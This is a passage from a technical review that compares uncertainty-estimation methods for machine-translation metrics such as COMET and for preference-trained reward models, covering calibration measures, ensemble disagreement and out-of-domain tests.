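Heteroscedastic regression gives COMET a second output for the variance and trains it with the same loss as each network in the original deep ensembles. This loss also changes how the network learns the score. An example's weight in training the predicted score μ̂ is proportional to 1/σ̂², so an example with a predicted standard deviation of 0.4 counts four times as much as one with 0.8. Ratings that the network predicts to be noisy therefore have less influence on the scores it learns.

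Direct uncertainty prediction uses a second network to predict the first one's errors. Zerva and colleagues scored held-out translations with plain COMET and recorded the size of each error, ε = |*y* − μ̂|, where *y* is the human score. The second network has nearly the same design, and receives COMET's score along with the three texts. It predicts an error size ε̂ by minimising

ε²/(2ε̂²) + ½ log ε̂².

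This is the heteroscedastic loss with ε in place of *y* − μ̂ and ε̂ in place of σ̂. If the errors on similar inputs are 0.3 and 0.9 equally often, the best prediction is 0.67, the root of their mean square. The examples must be held out because a network can partly memorise the scores it trained on, making its errors on them unusually small. Starting the second network from COMET's trained weights instead of from scratch made little difference, with average correlations of 0.182 and 0.177.

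Divergence minimisation learns from disagreement between annotators. If several people have rated the same translation, their ratings have a mean μ\* and a variance σ\*². The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted normal distribution is from the normal distribution of the ratings:

((μ\* − μ̂)² + σ\*²)/(2σ̂²) + ½ log(σ̂²/σ\*²) − ½.

For one translation, the best σ̂² is σ\*² plus the squared difference between the evaluator's predicted score and the annotators' mean. If three annotators give 60, 70 and 80 and the evaluator predicts 75, the best standard deviation is √(100 + 25) = 11.2. The method therefore learns the evaluator's own error as well as the annotators' disagreement, although it is meant to model only noise in the data.

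Quantile regression drops the normal distribution and predicts the ends of the interval. Zerva and Martins introduced it to translation evaluation and trained it with the pinball loss. To estimate the score that a share τ of human scores should fall below, the loss is

τ(*y* − *ŷ*) if *y* > *ŷ*, and (1 − τ)(*ŷ* − *y*) otherwise.

When a model is trained to predict the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for a human score one point above the estimate and 0.05 for a score one point below. The average penalty is lowest when 5% of the scores lie above the estimate. A 90% interval runs from the predicted 5th to the predicted 95th percentile, and the predicted median serves as the score. The interval can extend further on one side than on the other, for example when a translation may be much worse than it looks but hardly any better. A different confidence level requires training for other percentiles.

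### Which methods follow the errors best?

The table shows how well the uncertainty from each of these methods correlates with COMET's errors, and how much computing each method needs. The first two correlation columns are averages from Zerva and colleagues, and the third has pooled figures from Zerva and Martins.

| Method | Direct assessment, 16 pairs | MQM, 3 pairs | Direct assessment, pooled | Networks to train | Passes per translation |
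|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.106 | 0.179 | 0.04 | 1 | 100 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.07 | 5 | 5 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 0.177 | 0.307 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Heteroscedastic regression with dropout | 0.254 | 0.311 | – | 1 | 100 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.27 | 2 | 2 |
| Divergence minimisation | – | 0.296 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Quantile regression | – | – | 0.34 | 1, with three outputs | 1 |

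All the alternatives had higher average correlations than dropout and the ensemble. On direct assessments, however, dropout had a higher correlation than both heteroscedastic regression and direct prediction for seven of the 16 language pairs, including English to Czech, German, Japanese, Polish and Russian.

English–Chinese again has a large influence on the averages, with 0.728 for heteroscedastic regression, 0.722 for direct prediction and 0.083 for dropout. Without it, simple averages over the other 15 pairs are about 0.13 for both learned methods and 0.11 for dropout. The English–Chinese scores probably include a minority of very large errors that the two learned methods recognise. The negative log-likelihood for this pair supports this, falling from 1.016 with a fixed width to about 0.65 with either learned method. For English–Czech, it barely changed.

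The alternatives' advantage was more consistent on MQM, where each had a higher correlation than both dropout and the ensemble in all three language pairs. For Chinese–English, for example, direct prediction reached 0.386, compared with 0.253 for dropout and 0.157 for the ensemble.

Combining heteroscedastic regression with dropout gave the highest average correlation between uncertainty and error on direct assessments, and it improved on plain dropout in every language pair. But it still needs 100 passes, and its scores correlated slightly less with human scores (0.429 on average, compared with 0.443 for plain dropout). Because the uncertainty-error correlation compares each method's uncertainty with its own errors, a method can improve it partly by making additional errors that are easy to predict.

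Quantile regression has the highest pooled correlation, at only 0.34. Even perfectly predicted standard deviations would give that correlation if they varied by about 28% around their mean and errors were normal. A method can also raise its pooled correlation by learning which language pairs have larger errors. Heteroscedastic regression learned this, since one common factor gave its intervals similar coverage into English (about 90%) and out of English (about 88%).

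At scoring time, heteroscedastic regression takes a hundredth of the passes that dropout needs, and direct prediction a fiftieth.

### Coverage without recalibration

The alternatives differ more clearly from dropout and ensembles in coverage. With COMET on direct assessments, Zerva and Martins found that the original 90% intervals contained 82.0% of human scores for heteroscedastic regression, 86.0% for direct prediction, and 77.8% for quantile regression (78.7% in a version with the score in the middle of the interval). Dropout intervals contained 24%, and ensemble intervals 29%.

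Coverage is better because each loss is lowest when the intervals match the gap between the prediction and the human score. Training therefore makes the intervals include rating noise and shared error, which the spread of dropout samples or ensemble members leaves out. It also fits the intervals to the kind of direct assessment in the training data, often one person's rating, so they are too wide for the average opinion of many annotators.

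Heteroscedastic regression and quantile regression learn interval widths from the same examples they use to learn scores. Errors are usually larger on new translations than on those examples, which may explain why the intervals are still somewhat narrow. Direct prediction avoids this problem by training a second network on held-out errors. In the 2022 experiments, that network had also trained on other documents from the 2020 data that supplied the test set, while heteroscedastic regression had trained on scores from 2017 to 2019. Some of direct prediction's success may therefore come from training on data more similar to the test set.

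Direct prediction's intervals had to be only 1.11 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, which is the factor expected for intervals with 86% coverage if errors are normally distributed. Heteroscedastic regression needed a factor of about 1.28, close to the expected 1.23, while dropout needed 8.1, compared with an expected 5.4. The learned widths are therefore larger than dropout's and more nearly proportional to the errors. On BLEURT and UniTE, the three learned methods needed factors between 0.89 and 1.66, while dropout and ensembles needed 14 to 46.

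Quantile regression had the highest correlation of the three methods on COMET but the lowest coverage, so its interval widths tracked the size of the errors best but were too narrow overall. A developer who only needs to choose translations for review might prefer it as it is. Its intervals would need to be corrected against held-out scores before being used for worst-case estimates.

Zerva and Martins also tried a measure that needs no training, using the reference-free version of COMET. They scored each translation, then swapped it with the source and scored the pair again, using the difference between the two scores as the uncertainty. Its correlation with the errors was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the ensemble and −0.11 for dropout, whose wider intervals tended to have smaller errors. Coverage was higher than for dropout and the ensemble but still low. Since it takes only two passes,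 the measure could suit developers who have no human scores to train on.

### A good and a bad reference for the same translation

An evaluator that compares a translation with a faulty reference should be less confident in its score. Zerva and colleagues tested this on English–German data from 2021 that had four human references per sentence, each with an MQM score from an annotator. For every translation, they picked the best and worst references and kept only cases where their scores differed by at least 10 points, which corresponds to two major errors. They computed the uncertainty with each reference and counted how often it was lower with the better one.

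Heteroscedastic regression, with or without dropout, and divergence minimisation identified the good reference much more often than dropout alone, the ensemble or direct prediction. Adding dropout to heteroscedastic regression helped slightly. In one example, about a bill to extend the questioning of suspects to children aged 14 and over, the German translation was identical to the good reference. Heteroscedastic regression and divergence minimisation were more certain with that reference than with the error-filled one. Dropout alone was less certain with it, even though the evaluator only had to match identical texts.

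Zerva and colleagues conclude that heteroscedastic regression and divergence minimisation capture noise in the data better. But a network may instead have learned that low scores have larger errors. Since a bad reference usually lowers the score of a good translation, the network would then report more uncertainty without detecting that the reference was bad. Comparing only cases where both references led to similar scores could separate the two explanations.

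Direct prediction did poorly here despite its good coverage and correlation, so a method that predicts overall error well may still fail to detect a particular cause of error. Heteroscedastic regression is a better choice than direct prediction for a developer who wants to find faulty references.

### What the alternatives need from people

All four methods learn from human scores, which should be the kind of scores the user wants to predict. In the MQM comparison, Zerva and colleagues trained or fine-tuned every model on MQM scores from the previous year. When they repeated the test with models trained only on direct assessments, the average correlation was 0.129 for dropout, 0.123 for the ensemble, 0.115 for direct prediction and 0.079 for heteroscedastic regression, so the learned methods lost their advantage. If the way people rate translations changes, new ratings may therefore be needed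 before these methods are worth using.

Direct prediction also needs human scores that the evaluator has not trained on. With a fixed budget, setting ratings aside for the second network leaves fewer for training the evaluator.

Divergence minimisation has the most demanding data requirement, because several people must rate the same translation. The public direct assessments do not record disagreement between annotators, so Zerva and colleagues could train this method only on the much smaller MQM data from 2020. Three ratings also give a very rough estimate of disagreement. If ratings are normally distributed, the standard error of the sample variance is as large as the true variance. The method still had the highest correlation for English–German MQM scores, at 0.251, slightly above heteroscedastic regression at 0.236.

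The results also depend on the evaluator. On BLEURT, heteroscedastic regression had an average correlation of 0.285, no better than dropout's 0.287. Zerva and colleagues suggest that noisy inputs are harder to identify without the source text, which BLEURT does not use. Direct prediction still did better than dropout, with 0.374.

These correlations are higher than COMET's, but they don't mean that BLEURT is a better evaluator. BLEURT's mean squared error in this test was about 3.9, more than nine times COMET's, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with human scores. Its correlations may be higher because large systematic errors can be easy to predict. The researchers had not tuned BLEURT's training settings, so the official version might do better. In the 2024 study, quantile regression had much lower coverage on BLEURT than heteroscedastic regression or direct prediction, although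 quantile regression and direct prediction both had a pooled correlation of 0.33.

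## Are the methods calibrated for reward models trained on preferences?

The coverage figures so far come from evaluators that predict a rating. Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, so there is no human-assigned reward for an interval to contain, and researchers can't measure coverage directly. They instead check whether the preference probabilities implied by a reward model match people's choices, and whether ensemble members disagree most where the model is wrong. The probabilities are often fairly well calibrated, but in a direct test, disagreement was only weakly related to error.

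### Choices instead of scores

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' rewards into a preference probability. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P(chosen over rejected), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2.

Researchers can't check coverage on a single pair, even after converting the rewards into a probability. The interval might run from 65% to 80%, but the outcome is either 0 or 1, and both lie outside it. If 100 people judged the same pair and 73 chose A, that share would estimate the true probability with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but preference datasets usually have one or a few judgements per pair. Researchers therefore have to pool many pairs.

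### Offsets that no choice reveals

Adding the same constant to both answers' rewards does not change the preference probability, as in the earlier example where one head gives answers A and B rewards of 3 and 1 and the other gives them 13 and 11. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so subtracting each ensemble member's overall average reward does not remove it. Reward models trained on separate ratings don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the scale.

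Both heads in that example imply that people choose A 88% of the time. But the spread of the heads' scores is 7.1 for each answer, so intervals of two spreads on either side of the mean run from −6.1 to 22.1 for A and from −8.1 to 20.1 for B. *RewardUQ* derives bounds on the preference probability by comparing the upper end of one answer's interval with the lower end of the other's. Here the bounds are nearly 0% and 100%, even though both heads imply the same probability.

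Offsets can also hide disagreement between ensemble members about which answer is better. If one member gives answers A and B rewards of 2 and 0, and the other gives them 2 and 4, the members rank the answers in opposite orders, yet the spread of A's rewards is zero.

To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty proportional to (*r*A + *r*B)² for each training pair. For the member with rewards of 13 and 11, shifting them to 1 and −1 removes the penalty without changing its predictions. The member with 3 and 1 ends up at the same values, so the spread falls to zero. *RewardUQ* describes this centring as crucial and often overlooked. Even so, the best settings found in its search omitted the penalty from the head ensemble for three of the ten base models. In all three, another penalty kept the heads near their starting weights, which may also have limited the offsets.

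Measuring the spread of the difference *r*A − *r*B, or of the preference probability, avoids the problem because each member's offset cancels. The spread of a single answer's reward is harder to interpret. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preferences with the same settings, and the models gave very different rewards to one answer about who created Superman. Those rewards alone cannot show how much of the variation is real disagreement and how much is offset.

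### Calibration error for preference probabilities

For preferences, the expected calibration error (ECE) compares predicted probabilities with observed choices. Researchers sort the test pairs into bins by predicted probability and compute

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) |observed shareₘ − mean predicted probabilityₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of pairs in bin *m*. If a reward model predicts A with 90% probability for 1,000 pairs and people choose A in 800 of them, the gap in that bin is 0.10. The ECE for intervals, by contrast, averages gaps over nominal levels.

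*RewardUQ* includes every test pair twice, once in each order. Preference datasets list the chosen and rejected answers separately, and if the chosen answer always came first, the observed share of pairs in which the first answer was preferred would be 100% in every bin.

A low ECE does not mean that a reward model is useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that the ECE is zero for a predictor that returns the dataset's average for every input. When each pair appears in both orders, that average is 50%, so a reward model that gives every answer the same reward has an ECE of zero even though it cannot choose between any two answers.

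An accurate reward model can also have a high ECE. For example, doubling every reward raises a predicted probability of 73% to 88% without changing which answer wins. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) compared the calibration and accuracy of the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each test item has four candidate answers, and they converted the four rewards into probabilities that each answer is the best. The models' ranking by ECE correlated strongly but not perfectly with their ranking by accuracy. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a small error in such tasks can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. These were single reward models, so good preference calibration does not require dropout or an ensemble.

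### Bounds on the wrong side

*RewardUQ* also tests the bounds, with what it calls the expected bound calibration error (EBCE). It sorts the pairs into bins by their lower bound and computes

EBCE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) max(mean lower boundₘ − observed shareₘ, 0).

If the lower bound is 70%, the error in that bin is 0.10 when people choose A in 60% of the pairs and zero when they choose A in 95%. There is no need to test the upper bound separately, because reversing the order of the answers turns it into a lower bound.

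The measure penalises only bounds that lie on the wrong side of the observed share, so bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair have an error of zero. It therefore cannot detect bounds that offsets have made too wide. Even without offsets, the bounds tend to be wide because *RewardUQ* adds the spreads of the two answers' rewards. If the errors in the two rewards are independent and equally large, the range for the difference is 41% wider than it would be under the usual method of adding variances.

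Very narrow bounds can also pass. Because each pair appears in both orders, every overestimated probability has a counterpart underestimated by the same amount. If the bounds have no width, the EBCE is therefore half the ECE. A reward model with an ECE of 0.08 would have an EBCE of 0.04 without any estimate of uncertainty.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ from coverage. For a large group of pairs, an ensemble predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The true probability is 58% for half of the pairs and 88% for the other half. The members' reward differences have a spread of only 0.1, so a 90% interval for the probability runs from 70% to 76% and contains neither true value.

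| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average predicted probability | 73% |
| Observed share of choices for A | 73% |
| ECE | 0 |
| EBCE | 0 |
| Intervals that contain the pair's true probability | None |

The ensemble passes both tests because its errors cancel within the bin. Low calibration error for preferences is therefore compatible with the low coverage found for COMET, where 90% dropout intervals contained only 24% of human scores. In the COMET test, each interval had to contain the human score of its own translation. An equivalent of preference ECE for COMET would measure whether translations with a predicted score of 0.5 have an average human score of about 0.5, which can be true however narrow the intervals are. The preference probability also includes the randomness of people's choices, whereas UA-COMET's intervals leave out rating noise.

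### Do ensemble members disagree where the model is wrong?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the disagreement between ensemble members directly. They trained reward models to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, a small version of Gopher, with its own randomly initialized last layer. Training then adjusted the whole network. They also gave each training comparison a weight of 2 or 0, with equal probability and separately for each member, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons.

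With the full training set of about 93,000 comparisons, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models. But the main model, with 417 million parameters, correctly predicted people's choices in only about 62% of test pairs. A calibrated model with that accuracy must have an average confidence of about 62%, so it rarely assigned a high probability to either option.

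Gleave and Irving then used the uncertainty for active learning, in which the model selects the comparisons for people to judge. The aim is to learn more from fewer judgements. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one, until it had 4,096. They tried three rules:

- Pick the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- Pick one ensemble member at random and choose the pair that this member scores highest.
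- Pick the pair on which the members' probabilities vary most.

None of the three rules did significantly better than random selection over five training runs. The first may fail because it tends to select pairs on which people disagree, and another judgement of such a pair adds little information. Selecting by variation between ensemble members should avoid those pairs, since this variation is meant to measure only what the model has not learned. Its failure could mean either that the uncertainty estimates were poor or that all the comparisons were about equally informative.

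To separate these explanations, they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated it as an oracle. They sampled artificial choices from its predicted probabilities and trained new ensembles on part of the resulting data. Because they now knew the true probability for every pair, they could compute each ensemble's error exactly, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. They compared this error with the variance of the members' probabilities, a measure in which offsets cancel.

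The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42, so disagreement among members explained at most about 13% of the variation in the error. Noisy test ratings could explain the low correlations for COMET but not this one, because this test used the oracle's probabilities. Leaving out the random weighting of the data lowered the correlation slightly, but not significantly.

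Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs fewer human judgements because it keeps much of what the language model has already learned, but this also keeps the members alike. Gleave and Irving note that a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in earlier work, and that most research on ensembles had trained the networks from scratch.

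Eisenstein and colleagues' data support part of this explanation. They pretrained five T5 language models from different random starts and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For the smallest size on the Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when one reward model was used to select the best of several outputs, reward models from a different pretraining run scored the selected output significantly lower than those from the same run did. Shared pretraining therefore makes reward models more likely to make the same mistakes, although the study did not measure whether separate pretraining improves the correlation between disagreement and error.

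Gleave and Irving also thought that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough, because the correlation rose with the number of members. That seems optimistic, because with 42 members the standard error of the measured variance is already about 22% of the true variance if predictions are normally distributed. Adding members would reduce that error but would not make the members less alike.

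Their study covers one task and fairly small models, so active learning might work better elsewhere. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that random selection is hard to beat for modern language models, but it selects comparisons by the language model's own uncertainty and the difference in reward, so it does not test ensembles.

### Four designs on the same benchmark

*RewardUQ* offers a broader comparison with newer models. It covers the three cheaper designs described earlier and a Bayesian linear head:

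| Design | Versions | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 20 | Two layers of 128 units each |
| Low-rank adapters | 8 | Rank 16 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 20 passes | Dropout rate of 1%, 5% or 10% |
| Bayesian linear head | 1 | No repeated scoring |

The Bayesian linear head computes its uncertainty with a formula. An unchanged language model converts the prompt and answer into a vector *z*, and the reward is a weighted sum of its elements. The method approximates the posterior for the weights with a normal distribution, which gives the spread

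*u* = √(*z*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*z*), with *H* = Σ (*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)ᵀ + λ*I*.

The sum runs over the training pairs, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ sets the strength of the prior. The spread is large if *z* points in a direction in which the two answers in each training pair hardly differed. Such directions include those that represent what answers to the same prompt have in common, so this method also has the offset problem, in a different form. This may be one reason *RewardUQ* extends these intervals by only half of *u* on either side, compared with twice the spread for separate heads and dropout.

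None of these factors corresponds to a tested confidence level. A factor of two would give roughly 95% intervals if errors were normal and the spread had the right size, but the comparison tests neither condition. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses a head ensemble to choose preference data, also treats the factor as a setting to choose.

*RewardUQ* used base models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from the Skywork series, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork's developers had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. It trained the designs on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). It then tested them on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

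Before the test, a search on UltraFeedback selected each design's best settings from those with an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01 on validation data. The results therefore describe designs that had already passed a calibration check, and a developer who picks a dropout rate or penalty by hand may get worse results. UltraFeedback's preferences come from a language model's ratings, so passing the check does not establish that a design is calibrated to people's preferences.

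*RewardUQ* closely examined two base models trained on UltraFeedback, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For both, all four designs had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01 on RewardBench. The smaller model's probabilities clustered around 50%, which helps to keep the ECE low. Those further from 50% were slightly overconfident. Bounds with no width could reach an EBCE below 0.01 only if the ECE was below 0.02, so where the ECE was higher, the width of the bounds probably helped to keep the EBCE low.

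Across the other base models and datasets, the ECE typically stayed below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04. The low EBCE is little evidence that the bounds are good, since a model with an ECE of 0.08 would have an EBCE of 0.04 without any bounds. The clearest failure was the head ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the EBCE rose sharply. *RewardUQ* suggests that larger models can make the heads overfit.

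ECE values from other papers can differ because they concern different predictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also used RewardBench and reports an ECE of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 5.2% for its own best reward model. But it grouped scores into bad, normal and good answers, so its figures cannot be compared with those of *RewardUQ*.

### Which design did best?

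To rank the designs, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. With *w* as the share of correct predictions, and CT and CF as the shares of all predictions that are confident and correct or confident and wrong, the score is

CT / (*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)) − CF / ((1 − *w*) + 0.2*w*).

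Very wide intervals always overlap, so they score zero. This fills the gap left by the EBCE, but the score depends heavily on accuracy. A reward model that is right 80% of the time and has no intervals scores 0.40, because all its predictions count as confident. Adding intervals that flag half of the wrong predictions and a quarter of the correct ones raises the score to 0.44. A model with 85% accuracy and no intervals scores 0.50.

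The Bayesian linear head had the best score in most settings, but separate heads did better when the training data were UltraFeedback. Both designs keep the language model unchanged, and both scored much better when they started with a Skywork model. On the generic Qwen3 models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the language model during training.

*RewardUQ* concludes that the size and initial training of the base model matter most. The ranking score strongly rewards accuracy, so this is partly a finding about which reward models are accurate. It is still useful in practice because much earlier work started from generic language models. Gains diminished as models got larger. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because the larger models' confident errors did not fall as fast as their confident correct predictions rose.

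### Reward models trained on ratings

Some reward models learn from ratings of single answers, so their intervals could in principle be tested for coverage in the same way as COMET's. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared dropout and deep ensembles on three datasets of such ratings, but they measured error instead of coverage. They computed the mean squared error on the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty under each method, and used a random half as the baseline. Their own method predicts quantiles and adjusts the interval with held-out ratings.

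| Rating | Random half | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Pan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer) | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| Overall score (UltraFeedback) | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| Severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

Both dropout and the ensemble had much smaller errors in the half they were more certain about, so their uncertainty was somewhat useful for choosing which rewards to trust. Some of the gain may come from averaging, because each method made its own predictions as well as its own selection.

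The methods also tended to select answers whose ratings varied less. For helpfulness, Pan and colleagues report that the predictions explained 36% of the variance in ratings in the random half, 37% in the half that dropout selected and 40% in the half that the ensemble selected. Together with the squared errors, these figures imply that the variance of the ratings was about 0.95 in the random half and about 0.7 in the other two. Relative to the variance of the ratings, dropout's predictions were hardly better in the half it selected than in the random half.

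## What happens when the evaluator is applied out of domain?

Evaluators often score text unlike their training data, and their errors tend to grow on such text. To stay calibrated, their intervals have to widen in the same proportion. In small controlled experiments, Monte Carlo dropout hardly widened its intervals on unfamiliar inputs, whereas networks trained from different random starts disagreed more on them. The evidence from translation metrics is less clear because the charts and tables in the main test conflict. The problem is harder for reward models, because training a language model against one steers the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

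### When errors grow but the spread does not

In the earlier invented example, the error that all ensemble members share had a standard deviation of 0.3 and each member's own error had one of 0.15. A nominal 90% interval around one member's score contained the true quality 54% of the time. Suppose those figures describe news, and that the shared error doubles when the evaluator moves to medical abstracts. A developer who has widened the intervals to reach 90% coverage on news would then see these results:

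| Text | Shared error | Spread | Coverage, original intervals | Coverage, intervals widened on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.3 | 0.15 | 54% | 90% |
| Abstracts, same spread | 0.6 | 0.15 | 31% | 63% |
| Abstracts, doubled spread | 0.6 | 0.30 | 54% | 90% |

The widened intervals stay calibrated only if the spread doubles along with the error. It may not, because the members can all extrapolate in the same way. For example, news annotators might penalise translations that leave out part of the source, so every member learns to mark down translations much shorter than the source. But a short translation of a talk may be fine, because speakers repeat themselves. All five members might then score a good short translation at about −0.5, within 0.1 of each other, although annotators would give it 0.4. The members will disagree about talks only if several rules fit the news ratings equally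 well and different members have learned different rules.

Dropout is also weak here because the variance from the final layer depends on the size of its units' contributions, not on how familiar the text is. If unfamiliar text activates the units more weakly and every contribution shrinks by 20%, the standard deviation from that layer also shrinks by 20%.

### Translation metrics on biomedical text

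WMT, the main source of training ratings, often keeps the same domains, such as news, from one year to the next. Metrics may do well there partly because the text is familiar. To test this, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues collected about 25,000 MQM ratings of translated biomedical abstracts in 11 language pairs for *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024). The annotators were linguists with experience in medicine.

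A metric's correlation with human scores also depends on which translations are in the test, so correlations from two domains are not directly comparable. Zouhar and colleagues instead measured how much other metrics improved on BLEU, chrF and TER in each domain. These three older metrics compare the words or characters of a translation with the reference and are not trained on ratings. COMET and other metrics trained on ratings had a much smaller advantage over them on biomedical text than on WMT text, and for some the advantage disappeared. BERTScore, which compares the word representations of a pretrained language model without training on ratings, showed no such gap. The comparison assumes that the older metrics work equally well in both domains.

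The researchers then retrained COMET on three language pairs to find the cause. They measured its accuracy with Kendall's τ, the share of translation pairs that a metric ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. After one pass through the direct assessments and one through the MQM ratings, τ was 0.333 on WMT text and 0.280 on biomedical text. If there are no ties, COMET ranked 67% and 64% of pairs correctly. More training on WMT ratings did not sharply lower the biomedical figure, so the gap did not come from COMET losing an earlier ability to score biomedical text well.

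Further training the underlying language model on text from the domain improved BERTScore but not COMET. Biomedical ratings did help COMET, raising its correlation on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from fine-tuning on WMT ratings. Every member of a COMET ensemble learns from the same WMT ratings, so the members probably share the weakness, and different starting weights would not reveal it.

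Moving out of domain may change the size of a metric's scoring errors more than it changes how well the metric ranks segments. In the biomedical data, 72% of segments had no translation errors, and the rest had an average human score of −7.6 points. In the WMT data, 45% had no errors, and the rest averaged −4.1. The difference between segments with and without errors alone gives the human scores a standard deviation of 3.4 points on biomedical text and 2.0 on WMT text. A metric that ranked both kinds of text equally well could therefore be further off, in points, on the biomedical segments that contain errors.

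COMET remained the best metric for biomedical text in absolute terms. A user could reasonably keep using it for such text, but would probably need wider intervals. Zouhar and colleagues tested only one unseen domain and measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether dropout or an ensemble would have widened the intervals enough.

### News against talks

Zerva and colleagues examined interval width directly. They applied COMET models fine-tuned on MQM ratings of news from 2020 to two test sets from 2021, one of news and one of TED talks. Both sets had MQM ratings for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. They compared the mean predicted variance on the two sets, expecting it to be higher for the talks.

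Their bar chart for English–Russian shows the opposite for Monte Carlo dropout and the deep ensemble, whose uncertainty was lower on the talks. Heteroscedastic regression gave about the same uncertainty in both domains. Only direct uncertainty prediction, which trains a second network on the first one's errors, gave higher uncertainty on the talks. It did so for English–German too, but not for Chinese–English, where Zerva and colleagues suspect that noisier data interfered. Dropout's variance fell in all three language pairs. They conclude that disagreement between versions of a model is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, and cite a 2021 study by Ulmer and Cinà, who found such methods unstable on unfamiliar data.

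The numerical tables in the same paper give a different picture. These are the English–Russian results:

| Method | Change in the chart | Mean variance, news | Mean variance, talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Down | 0.243 | 0.238 |
| Deep ensemble | Down | 0.100 | 0.346 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | About level | 0.104 | 0.151 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | Up | 0.608 | 0.300 |
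| Fixed-width baseline | – | 0.338 | 0.229 |

In the table, the ensemble's variance more than triples on the talks, while the variance from direct prediction halves. Recalibration may explain why the table and the chart conflict. The researchers set aside half of the ratings for the talks, about 4,000 segments per language pair, to rescale the variances. The table's values are therefore fitted to human scores for talks, but the chart may show unadjusted variances. If so, the chart is the better guide for a user who has no ratings from the new domain.

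It is also doubtful that COMET's errors grew. The mean squared error used for the fixed-width baseline, averaged over the three language pairs, fell by about a third, from 0.371 on news to 0.257 on talks. The correlation between plain COMET's scores and the human scores rose from 0.377 to 0.465. Ratings of talks may have varied less, which would reduce the squared error, but smaller variation would normally lower the correlation too. By these measures COMET was at least as accurate on talks, so somewhat narrower intervals could have been correct. The chart shows that dropout and the ensemble did not react to the change of domain as the researchers expected, but it is weak evidence that their intervals were too narrow.

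The uncertainty-error correlation is more informative here, because rescaling the variances changes it little. The table averages it over the three language pairs, along with the expected calibration error (ECE) after recalibration:

| Method | Correlation, news | Correlation, talks | ECE, news | ECE, talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.179 | 0.109 | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 0.291 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
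| Heteroscedastic regression | 0.307 | 0.312 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 0.285 | 0.300 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

On the talks, the ensemble's spread tracked the errors almost as closely as the two learned methods did. Dropout's spread became less informative, and its ECE doubled even after recalibration on talks. It therefore seems too simple to say that dropout and ensembles both fail out of domain.

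The test covers only one evaluator, one new domain and three language pairs. The 2020 ratings used for fine-tuning did not include English–Russian, the language pair in the paper's main chart, so for that pair even the news test differed somewhat from the fine-tuning data. Talks and news may also be closer to each other than either is to biomedical abstracts. A stricter test would use a domain where errors are known to be larger and report coverage before and after recalibration.

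### Dropout in a gap between training examples

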